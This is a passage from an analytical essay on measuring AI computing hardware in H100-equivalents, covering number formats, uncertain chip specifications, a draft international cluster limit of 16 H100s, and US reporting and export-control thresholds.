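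A later article, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, mixes dense and sparse rates in its comparison table. It lists the B200's dense 16-bit rate, 2.25 petaFLOP/s, beside a B300 rate of 5 petaFLOP/s that includes sparsity. This makes the B300 look more than twice as fast at 16 bits, although its rack version is only 11% faster than a B200 on a board. Converting the B300's listed rate without halving it gives 5.1 H100-equivalents, double the correct figure.

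Rubin breaks the pattern at a different step, between 16 and 8 bits. Its 8-bit rate is 4.4 times its 16-bit rate, while its 4-bit rate is twice its 8-bit rate, as Epoch AI would expect. Compared with a B300 in a rack, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits and 3.5 times as fast at 8 bits. Its conversion ratio is therefore 4.0 if the definition uses 16-bit rates and 8.8 if it uses 8-bit rates.

Rubin is close to the invented chip that quadruples its rate at 8 bits, so the "or" in the draft agreement's definition could matter a lot in practice. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner who used the FP16 rate could keep three Rubin chips, while an inspector who used the highest TPP would allow one. NVIDIA still calls all of Rubin's specifications preliminary, so the ratios may change, but a small revision wouldn't close a gap of more than two to one.

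Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because it can mean FP8 or INT8. The H100 is equally fast in both, but with the B300, NVIDIA kept FP8 fast and cut INT8 speed sharply. The rack's INT8 total works out to about 167 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a quarter of the older A100's INT8 speed. Measured by INT8, a B300 would count as 0.08 H100-equivalents and a Rubin chip as 0.13. A rule can't use FP8 alone either, because the A100 has an INT8 rating but no FP8 rating. Taking the faster of the two, as Epoch AI does, gives a sensible result for all these chips.

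So Epoch AI's claim holds for the older chips and the B200, but it is getting weaker because the exceptions, the B300 and Rubin, are now NVIDIA's main products. According to Epoch AI's account of NVIDIA's sales, the B300 made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue by the autumn of 2025, and Rubin is now going into full production. No two of the three definitions give the same result for both chips. The 8-bit and 16-bit definitions agree on the B300 but differ by more than a factor of two on Rubin. Using the highest TPP instead of 8-bit performance makes the B300's result 50% higher and leaves Rubin's unchanged.

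### How much 4-bit speed is worth

Whether 2.5 or 3.8 is the better value for a B300 depends on how people use FP4. IFP concluded in December 2025 that FP4 rates exaggerated Blackwell's advantage over Hopper.

FP8 was then the leading format for training. Industry contacts told IFP that AI companies weren't yet using FP4 in a way that benefited from Blackwell's extra speed. OpenAI had trained its GPT-OSS model partly in FP4, but the calculations mixed in longer numbers, so they had to run on the chips' slower FP8 circuits. Google and Anthropic relied on TPUs and Trainium chips, which didn't support 4-bit training.

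A trained model runs in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's input, and arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. FP4 can speed this up a lot if the whole calculation runs in 4 bits. In the second stage, decode, the model produces its answer token by token, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Storing the weights in FP4 halves this traffic compared with FP8. But an H100 can also store the weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8, so the B300's faster FP4 arithmetic adds little at this stage.

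This evidence supports 2.5 as a description of how companies were using the B300 in 2025, but less strongly as a forecast. According to IFP, NVIDIA had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, its version of FP4, in early research without losing much quality compared with FP8. NVIDIA reports that models run in NVFP4 are often within about 1% of their FP8 accuracy. The data sheet for Rubin now lists "NVFP4 training". IFP expected FP4 to become more useful, but cited Epoch AI's finding that earlier formats took three to four years to spread.

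The choice of performance measure can change the result of an analysis more than errors in counting chips. IFP estimated how much more AI computing capacity the United States would produce than China in 2026 with no chip exports or smuggling. The estimate was 21 times as much using FP8 rates for Blackwell chips and 49 times using FP4 rates. An earlier IFP estimate, based on TPP, was 31 times.

TPP compromises by counting a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit operation, whether or not anyone can train a model with it. IFP warns that this makes comparisons between Hopper and Blackwell misleading, which seems right for estimates of present capacity. But a legal limit has to cover what an owner could do with the chips over several years. If developers learn to train in FP4, they will get the extra speed from hardware they already have, so an inspector who had counted each B300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents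 could not detect the increase by looking for new chips.

NVIDIA's data sheet for Rubin lists FP4 performance of 50 petaFLOP/s for inference (running a finished model), which includes sparsity, and 35 petaFLOP/s for training, which is dense. Anyone who counts FP4 could mistakenly use the inference figure, which would raise Rubin's TPP from 140,000 to 200,000 and its conversion ratio from 8.8 to 12.6.

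### Chips with uncertain specifications

The calculations so far assume that someone has published a reliable rate. For Chinese chips this is often untrue. The Siyuan 590, an AI chip from the Beijing company Cambricon, has three competing figures, which Epoch AI collected from press reports:

- An INT8 rate of 512 TOPS gives 512 ÷ 1,979 = 0.26.
- A TPP of 4,493, which the press attributes to the research firm Bernstein, gives 4,493 ÷ 15,824 = 0.28.
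- An FP16 rate of 345 TFLOP/s gives 345 ÷ 989 = 0.35.

The three figures are inconsistent, although differences like these could be genuine if the chip gained little speed at 8 bits. A 16-bit rate of 345 TFLOP/s implies a TPP of 5,520, well above Bernstein's 4,493. Bernstein's figure implies either 281 TFLOP/s at 16 bits or 562 TOPS at 8 bits, and neither matches the other reports. At least one figure must be wrong or describe another version of the chip.

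Press reports put the Siyuan 590 at roughly 80% of the A100's performance. This gives some support to the INT8 figure, since 512 is 82% of the A100's 624, whereas the FP16 figure would make the chip 11% faster than an A100. But the FP16 figure also appears on a slide that Cambricon's co-founder Chen Yunji reportedly showed in a keynote speech. If so, it comes more directly from the manufacturer than the other two figures do. Epoch AI uses 0.26 as its central estimate and says the evidence is uncertain. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could keep 61 of these chips at the lowest ratio and 45 at the highest.

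Huawei's Ascend 910B has an even wider spread. The usual figure is 320 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which matches Bernstein's TPP of 5,120 and gives a ratio of 0.32, about the same as an A100. But Huawei makes several variants of the chip, with published rates from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s, which give ratios from 0.28 to 0.40. The INT8 rates are twice the 16-bit rates, so changing the format doesn't narrow the range. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences in performance between variants, in which case an inspector would need to know which variant a chip is.

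The newer Ascend 910C is easier to convert. Its usual 16-bit figure is 800 TFLOP/s, which may be rounded, and SemiAnalysis gives 780. Epoch AI assumed the 8-bit rate, so the agreement between the chip's two ratios in the table doesn't support the claim about formats. IFP calculates that the H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C, which implies a ratio of 0.76, at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

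Epoch AI handles uncertainty about the conversion rate by simulation. It draws a rate at random from the plausible range, calculates the total capacity, repeats this many times and reports the range of results. This works well for estimating how much capacity Huawei has sold. But it doesn't help an inspector who needs a single number to decide whether 50 Ascend 910Bs, which have a capacity somewhere between 14 and 20 H100-equivalents, are over the limit.

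### What a rule has to specify

A rule that uses H100-equivalents as a legal limit should name one measure and the formats that count towards it. Epoch AI's 8-bit method suits estimates of present capacity, but the highest TPP in any format seems safer for a limit. If the limit counted only 16-bit speed, a manufacturer could keep that speed low and put all the extra speed into shorter formats. NVIDIA did this to some extent with Rubin, presumably because its customers want fast 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The drawback of using the highest TPP is that owners of B300s would have to count 4-bit speed even if they never used it.

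The rule also has to specify that rates are dense and that a "chip" means a complete package, to prevent disputes over how to count dies and superchips. It needs to identify the exact version of each chip, because a B300 in a rack has a higher rating than a B300 on a board, and the variants of the Ascend 910B differ by more than 40%. An official list of ratios would settle most of this, but chips not yet on the list would still need a formula.

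A conversion rule must also cover chips whose specifications are missing or contradictory. One option is to count a chip at its highest credible rating until the manufacturer documents a lower one. The Siyuan 590 would then count as 0.35 H100-equivalents. This could be unfair to owners, who may have no influence over what Cambricon publishes, but using the lowest credible rating would reward manufacturers for keeping their specifications vague.

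Rounding conversion ratios can change whether hardware exceeds a limit. Seven B200s on a board have a combined 16-bit rate of 15,750 TFLOP/s, or 15.9 H100-equivalents, which is just under a limit of 16. With the ratio rounded to 2.3, the same seven chips come to 16.1 and exceed the limit. An inspector should therefore add up the unrounded rates, then divide the total by the H100's rate.

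## A limit on clusters: the 16 H100-equivalent proposal

Developers train large models on many chips at once, so a rule about AI hardware has to specify which chips count together. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement does this with the "covered chip cluster" (CCC), a group of chips whose computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100 SXMs. A CCC must be kept in a facility that the government has declared to an international inspectorate, and inspectors monitor how the chips are used.

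### Adding up the chips

A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' TPP, so the rule can handle a mixture of models. The limit is a TPP of 253,184. Suppose a laboratory has eight H100s and twenty A100s. Its total is

(8 × 15,824) + (20 × 4,992) = 226,432

or 14.3 H100-equivalents, which is under the limit. Eight more A100s would bring it to 16.8. The draft uses the phrase "effective computing capacity", but the sum makes no deduction for slow links or idle time. It takes every chip at its rated peak.

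Chips belong to the same networked cluster if any one of these conditions holds:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- They are networked to run workloads together.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. It is slow by the standards of AI hardware. NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second, or 7,200 Gbit/s, which is 288 times as fast. The test counts only traffic between servers and adds the links together, so three 10 Gbit/s connections are enough to meet it.

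The condition about place will probably matter most, but the draft doesn't define "physically co-located", which could mean sharing a room, a building or a campus. One of the draft's examples is three H100 servers "residing in the same building", with no mention of a cable between them. On that reading, three unrelated companies that each rent space for one server in a commercial data centre would together form a covered cluster. This may be workable because the draft puts the duty on governments. A government would declare the building, and inspectors wouldn't need to know whose cluster it was.

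Governments would have 120 days to find all covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the proposed inspectorate. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

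Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, but chips in clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to bigger facilities, where their owners could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. But cloud customers chose to, and a hospital or university that bought its own server may have had reasons to keep it in the building.

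### Checking the draft's examples

Scher and colleagues list several systems that their definition would cover. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 36 GB200 superchips, with 72 Blackwell GPUs in total, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs. Google rates its TPU v6e at 918 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Example | Calculation | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
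| GB200 NVL72 | 72 × 5,000 ÷ 1,979 | 182 | 11 |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers | 3 × 8 × 1 | 24 | 1.5 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 × 780 (or 800) ÷ 989 | 303–311 | 19 |
| 32 TPU v6e chips | 32 × 918 ÷ 989 | 29.7 | 1.9 |

All four exceed the limit by so much that they would still be over it in any number format. The list ends with "every supercomputer", which can't be checked by calculation because the word has no agreed size. The Otus machine has 108 H100s, nearly seven times the limit.

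The definition is unclear about clusters of exactly 16 H100-equivalents, such as two eight-chip H100 servers, and the examples don't cover this case. A cluster is covered if it has "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents, but the paragraph that exempts small clusters describes them as having "less than" 16. The commentary calls 16 the size of the largest unmonitored cluster allowed, so the intention is clear enough. Rounding causes another problem. An inspector who used the H100's 8-bit TPP of 15,832 would get 253,312 for sixteen chips, which is 128 above the limit, so the rule would forbid an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s. A sentence in an annex could fix both problems.

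With newer hardware, a single ordinary server exceeds the limit. Eight B200s on a board have a TPP of 288,000, or 18.2 H100-equivalents. A small company could therefore buy two H100 servers without declaring them, but would have to put a single B200 server in a monitored facility.

### Memory as a second test

The definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for sixteen 80 GB H100s, however slow its chips are. Scher and colleagues added this test to help prevent illicit training spread across separate groups of chips.

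The proposal also expresses its memory limit in H100-equivalents, although it defines the unit as computing capacity. This can cause confusion, because a chip's value can differ between throughput and memory. An A100 with 80 GB counts as 0.32 by throughput and 1 by memory. The table shows how many chips of each kind an owner could keep outside a declared facility under each test alone. The memory sizes for the A100s and the H200 come from the hardware list in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), a study of how to recognise AI training from chips' routine measurements.

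| Chip | Memory per chip | Most chips allowed by throughput | Most chips allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 40 GB | 50 | 32 |
| A100, 80 GB | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H100 SXM, standard | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H100 SXM, 94 GB variant | 94 GB | 16 | 13 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| TPU v6e | 32 GB | 17 | 40 |

The lower number applies. Ten H200s are only ten units by throughput, but they hold 1,410 GB and are over the limit. The laboratory with eight H100s and twenty A100s is also over, because it has 1,440 GB even if its A100s are the 40 GB version.

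So the memory test sets the limit for most of these NVIDIA chips. It lowers the allowance most for the 80 GB A100, from 50 chips to 16. Sixteen A100s running in FP16 at half their peak speed would need almost 13 years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft bans training. For old chips, the memory test is therefore stricter than the time calculation requires.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for pausing large training runs, with operations or operations per second as the main trigger. They think the speed of memory and interconnect can inform secondary checks but is too complex and variable to be a clear trigger. That objection is weaker against the draft's test, which measures the size of the memory rather than its speed, because an inspector can read the size from a data sheet and add it up as easily as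 TPP.

The bigger weakness is in the drafting. Scher and colleagues mention capacity but not memory when they restate the limit in Article V, which contains the duty to declare clusters, and again in the appendix on finding chips. A government that wanted to keep its A100s could cite Article V, although that article refers back to the definition that includes memory.

### How long sixteen H100s would take

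The argument for 16 H100-equivalents starts from the draft's limits on training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training operations instead. They set the monitoring threshold at 10²² FLOP because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below the level of strong models in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. The figure of 16 is derived from these thresholds, so the case for it also depends on operations being a good guide to danger.

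The derivation uses the formula for training compute, rearranged to give the time:

L = C ÷ (N × H × U)

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips train in FP8 at 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". Sixteen H100s then reach the monitoring threshold in

10²² ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 632,000 seconds = 7.3 days

The ban threshold is a hundred times higher, so reaching it takes 731 days, or two years. In FP16 the chips run at half the speed, so both times double, to 14.6 days and four years.

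FP8 is the better assumption for a legal limit because developers do train in it and the draft counts FP8 operations in full. The assumed utilisation is high, which shortens the violator's estimated training times. At 35%, the FP8 times would be 10 days and nearly three years.

The table repeats this calculation for other cluster sizes to show how the time changes. The last column gives the point at which authorities are expected to have registered clusters of each size, according to the appendix on finding chips.

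| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP (FP8) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (FP8) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (FP16) | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 56 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 234 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 64 years | Never |

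For clusters of 1,000 chips down to 16, the registration date falls close to when a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run in FP8. Searching in this order is sensible because the clusters that could break the rule soonest come first. But the appendix's schedule conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster. Governments following the schedule would miss that deadline by about 20 months.

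The calculation shows only that 16 H100s are poorly suited to reaching 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues describe such a run as "somewhat impractical". They accept that an undeclared cluster could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval. In six months it could do 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, 25 times that level. The draft would still forbid an unapproved run of that size, but the hardware limit wouldn't prevent it.

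The calculation leaves out the draft's ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s would reach that threshold in 73 days in FP8, or 146 days in FP16. Scher and colleagues explain that the threshold is lower because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are freely available, so nobody can stop people from using them, but governments could try to stop large modifications. The limit of 16 supports this ban much less than the ban on new models, which is a weakness if the two matter equally. Keeping the two-year margin for post-training would mean a limit of 1.6 H100-equivalents, which nobody could enforce.

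### Safety, cost and detection

Even with a long wait, the limit is justified only if the work that small clusters can finish is acceptable. Scher and colleagues think that training on 16 H100s "in a realistic time frame" probably poses minimal risk, provided that the agreement also restricts research into better algorithms. Without those restrictions, the argument for 16 would eventually fail as algorithms improved.

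The limit would burden few ordinary people, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody would cross the line by accident with "a few old gaming consoles", which seems right for households. But one B200 server is over the limit, and a university department or a young company might well own one. The evidence in the draft is about individuals, so it does not show that few organisations would be affected.

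The remaining reason is that smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. Electricity explains much of the difference. An H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips alone need about 11 kilowatts in a cluster of 16 and 70 megawatts in a cluster of 100,000. The larger cluster also needs substations and transmission lines that are visible in satellite images.

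The appendix rates eleven ways of finding chips. Satellites and power monitoring are no help for clusters of 100 or fewer. For clusters of 16, the appendix rates only four methods as very useful to domestic authorities: mandatory reporting, programmes that store chips or pay owners for them, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. All four depend on owners coming forward or on somebody trading chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden hardware to fail first, and this applies most strongly to clusters of this size.

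Scher and colleagues expect a limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce, and say they chose it partly because anything lower would be even less feasible. Yet they also say the limit may have to come down, for instance to 8. With a limit of 8, an owner could keep one H100 server, and a cluster at the limit would need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in FP8. But more small owners would exceed it, and inspectors would have to find clusters that draw less than 6 kilowatts.

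Under the draft, the inspectorate's director-general could lower the limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A reduction that lasted only a month would leave little time to find the newly covered clusters.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, raise a more general difficulty with any exact number. They leave their own threshold at "thousands" of high-end chips because a precise figure could suggest that someone knows a particular quantity to be significant. A slightly smaller cluster can usually do the same work in slightly more time. The table of training times shows no sudden change at 16, and the same argument would support a limit of 12 or 24 about as well. A limit can still be reasonable when its exact value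 is arbitrary, as with speed limits, but the argument supports a range. Within that range, 16 is a practical choice because it equals two standard H100 servers.

Baker and colleagues also warn that checks on small clusters need greater precision. Many verification methods rely on sampling and estimates, so they can miss a small violation, especially one that involves a tiny share of the world's computing capacity. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is about a millionth of the world total, which Epoch AI estimates at more than 15 million. Baker and colleagues prefer a limit in the thousands of chips because they want to verify rules on frontier developers, who use thousands of chips for months, though they concede that smaller deployments of a frontier model might be dangerous too. Scher and colleagues instead want to stop anyone from training above a fixed number of operations, which a cluster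 of 1,000 H100s could exceed in under two weeks. If Scher and colleagues' training threshold is right, a limit in the thousands is far too high.

### Gaming cards

The hardest case for a low limit is hardware that people buy for other purposes. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the same computing power as 33 H100s of the same period, measured by dense INT8 operations. Each card is worth about a third of an H100-equivalent, so 49 of them would exceed the limit by throughput. Fewer cards can exceed the memory limit. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a newer gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, so 40 cards hold exactly 1,280 GB and a 41st puts the cluster over the limit.

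A gamer is unlikely to have 41 graphics cards, but an animation studio or a small business that rents out computing time might. At consumer prices the cards would cost far less than $500,000, so the rule could apply to owners with less money than the figure for H100s suggests.

It isn't certain that the rule applies to these cards. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites the draft as an example of a proposal that generally doesn't cover consumer hardware, but the draft's text suggests otherwise. Its definition of AI chips includes GPUs and allows for hardware that wasn't designed for AI "but can be effectively repurposed". In the commentary, Scher and colleagues say they rely on total capacity because there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. The agreement requires monitoring of chips that could train or run AI models and together exceed the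 threshold, so a room with fifty gaming cards would be covered, although a single card is exempt.

In an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, two members of the same team, asked which computing clusters need monitoring and named gaming GPUs and consumer processors among the doubtful cases. Baker and colleagues still list high-end gaming cards as an edge case, along with older AI chips such as the A100, ordinary processors with powerful AI modules, and small data centres.

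Counting by capacity treats equal computing power equally, however the chips are marketed, but verifying a limit is harder in practice. Baker and colleagues argue that a government that wants to verify the use of tens of AI chips must also be able to verify that nobody has secretly assembled 100 gaming cards. Shops sell these cards to the public, so checking could mean intruding on people with no interest in AI. That is their main reason for preferring a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues share this concern. They describe monitoring consumer computers as morally undesirable, whether or not it would work, and defend their restrictions on research partly as a way to avoid needing it. But cards with a third of an H100's computing capacity are already on sale, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes close to the hardware they want to leave alone, and a limit of 8 would come closer.

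### The American line at 10²⁰

The United States briefly had a threshold for clusters too, and it was several thousand times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The owner had to report the cluster's existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to machines that met all of these tests:

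- They were in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines.
- They had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order didn't specify a number format or whether to count sparsity. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at the chip's dense 16-bit rate, 50,500 at its dense 8-bit rate, and 25,300 at the data sheet's 8-bit rate with sparsity, which is double the dense rate. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold therefore varied fourfold, for the same reasons that H100-equivalents are ambiguous.

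At 8 bits, the American line was about 3,200 times as high as the draft agreement's. Much of the gap comes from the training thresholds behind the two rules. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Applying their two-year standard to 10²⁶ operations gives a limit of 1,600 H100-equivalents, and the American line was still about 30 times as high. A cluster on the American line could do 10²⁶ operations in 23 days at 50% utilisation. The order was meant to identify clusters that could train a reportable model within weeks, while the draft is meant to cover every cluster that could complete a forbidden run in less than about two years.

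The draft also counts chips together if they meet any one of its conditions about place and networking, while the order required a shared site and a fast network as well as the capacity. A large group of machines without a fast network could therefore fall outside the American rule but still be covered by the draft if they were in the same building. The order required only a report, while the draft requires a monitored facility and inspectors, who may be permanently on site.

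The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the following six months (Federal Register, 2024). A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. The bureau already had some information from a compulsory survey of AI developers in January 2024.

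*BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the new cluster test. The test kept the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second but added "without sparsity", which ruled out reading the threshold as 25,300 H100s and left the other two readings. It no longer required the cluster to be in a single data centre. The networking threshold rose from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, and another law firm, Mayer Brown (2024), describes it as higher than the order's. The increase narrowed the rule, because a cluster with 200 Gbit/s links would have met the old condition but not the new one. Both figures are well above the draft agreement's 25 Gbit/s, which is a total for all the links between servers.

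Neither American measure lasted. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised the rule.

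## Total processing performance in US export rules

The American export controls on AI chips outlasted the executive order and are still in force. They set limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is defined without reference to the H100 and which an exporter can calculate for any chip from its data sheet. At first the limits applied to individual chips. Since 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used TPP to measure the combined performance of the chips in an order, a country or a data centre.

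### The thresholds for a single chip

The controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The thresholds are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of goods that may need an export licence. The table shows the thresholds the Bureau published in February 2025. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area of silicon in square millimetres.

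| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Lowest TPP in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, first test | 4,800 or more | any | 0.30 |
| a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 0.10 |
| b, first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 0.15 |
| b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 0.10 |

A chip that meets any one of these tests falls under the entry. Paragraph a covers the stronger chips, and paragraph b covers a band of weaker ones, which exporters can ship under a licence exception that requires them to notify BIS. A separate paragraph covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, which BIS measures by bandwidth per square millimetre. A November 2026 rule changed the list of countries for which exporters need a licence, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists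 no change to the thresholds.

The best-known figure is 4,800. In H100-equivalents it is

4,800 ÷ 15,824 = 0.30

The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, or 0.32 H100-equivalents, which is 4% above the threshold of 4,800. BIS explains that a chip reaches the threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The A100 performs 624 trillion at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits.

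For chips with several number formats, BIS compares the highest TPP with the thresholds. It counts only dense rates and uses the highest one the manufacturer claims. These rules settle the question that the draft agreement leaves open. For an export licence, a B300 in a rack therefore has a TPP of 60,000, even if the buyer never uses the 4-bit mode. BIS also adds up the TPP of all the processing units on a chip, so a designer can't lower the total by dividing the arithmetic among several units.

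Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. This exemption covers most consumer products, but not the most powerful gaming cards. The card that Baker and colleagues value at about a third of an H100 would have a TPP of roughly 5,200. BIS offers licence exceptions for such cards, but these don't cover A100s sold for data centres.

### Performance density and chips designed to fit

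Under the first version of the rule, a chip needed a licence only if its total processing performance reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. NVIDIA exploited the second condition within weeks with the A800, an A100 with its links cut from 600 to 400 GB per second, and later with the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the full 16-bit speed of the originals, so an H800 was still one H100-equivalent, and Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

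A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old tests with paragraphs a and b. BIS presented the package as a way to close loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Dropping the test for links would have dealt with the A800 and H800. But a TPP threshold alone leaves a second loophole, because a buyer can order more chips that are each below it. Performance density is there to close this one. The H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is

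15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4

If a manufacturer divided the H100 design into four smaller chips that could together replace it, each would have a TPP of 3,956, well below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be 19.4, more than three times the limit of 5.92, and it would need a licence.

The density limits don't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. An H100 divided into ten parts would give ten chips with a TPP of 1,582 each, which the entry doesn't cover. The buyer would have to connect all ten to get the capacity of one H100, which costs money, uses more electricity and reduces speed. BIS presumably accepted this because a lower threshold would have covered more ordinary products.

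A designer can also avoid the controls by spreading the same performance over more silicon. A chip with a total processing performance just below 2,400 avoids paragraph b if its performance density is under 3.2, which takes more than 750 square millimetres of silicon. Just below 4,800, the density must be under 1.6, which takes about 3,000 square millimetres, more than three dies the size of the H100's. Adding cheap, older silicon to the package doesn't help, because BIS counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

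NVIDIA's H20 falls just outside both tests in paragraph b. Its TPP is 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400. Its density is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2, because it has 15% of the H100's rated arithmetic speed on the same large die. In April 2025 the US government required licences for it anyway, because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth.

The A800, the H800 and the H20 were all legal products. When a threshold is published, engineers know exactly how much performance to remove, and a company with billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake will remove no more than that. Converting the thresholds into H100-equivalents wouldn't change this. The 2023 rule still worked better than the 2022 version, at least for training, because NVIDIA had to give up most of the chip's speed to make the H20 legal.

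### Chips whose TPP nobody has documented

A factory that makes a chip for another company may not know how fast the chip will be, and the customer may have reason to understate its speed. BIS therefore requires the factory to presume that a chip falls under paragraph a and is meant for data centres if its design is advanced enough.

The factory can overcome the presumption with a data sheet from a designer that BIS trusts, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. To estimate the number of transistors, the factory multiplies the area of the die by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre. This may overstate the count considerably, but if the estimate is still under the limit, the factory can safely ship the chip.

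Here a transistor count is used in place of TPP when nobody can verify the TPP. The substitute is crude because two chips with the same number of transistors can differ greatly in speed. But it puts the burden of proof on the designer, which seems right when the alternative is to trust an unsupported claim. The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome for designers in some countries.

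### The AI Diffusion rule's allocations

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended TPP from single chips to national stockpiles. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. Companies from the United States and 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could mostly continue as before. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out, and all other countries received allocations.

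Each country in this last group could have chips with a total TPP of 790 million by the end of 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 49,924 H100-equivalents

The usual description of the allocation as "about 50,000 H100s" is therefore correct. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could receive double that amount. Chips that broke down or left the country no longer counted toward the allocation.

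Small orders needed no licence. One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 = 1,699.95 H100-equivalents

This matches the usual figure of 1,700, although an order for exactly 1,700 H100s would have exceeded the limit by 800 TPP. BIS described such quantities as well below what the most advanced models need, but under the draft agreement's assumptions, 1,700 H100s would reach its ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week.

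Companies that passed a security review could apply for much larger allocations, which applied to each company in each country and rose every quarter until 2027. BIS based them on the clusters it expected leading developers to need, minus about twelve months of growth. In TPP the figures look arbitrary, but in H100-equivalents they don't:

| Period | Cumulative TPP | H100-equivalents, to the nearest hundred |
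|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
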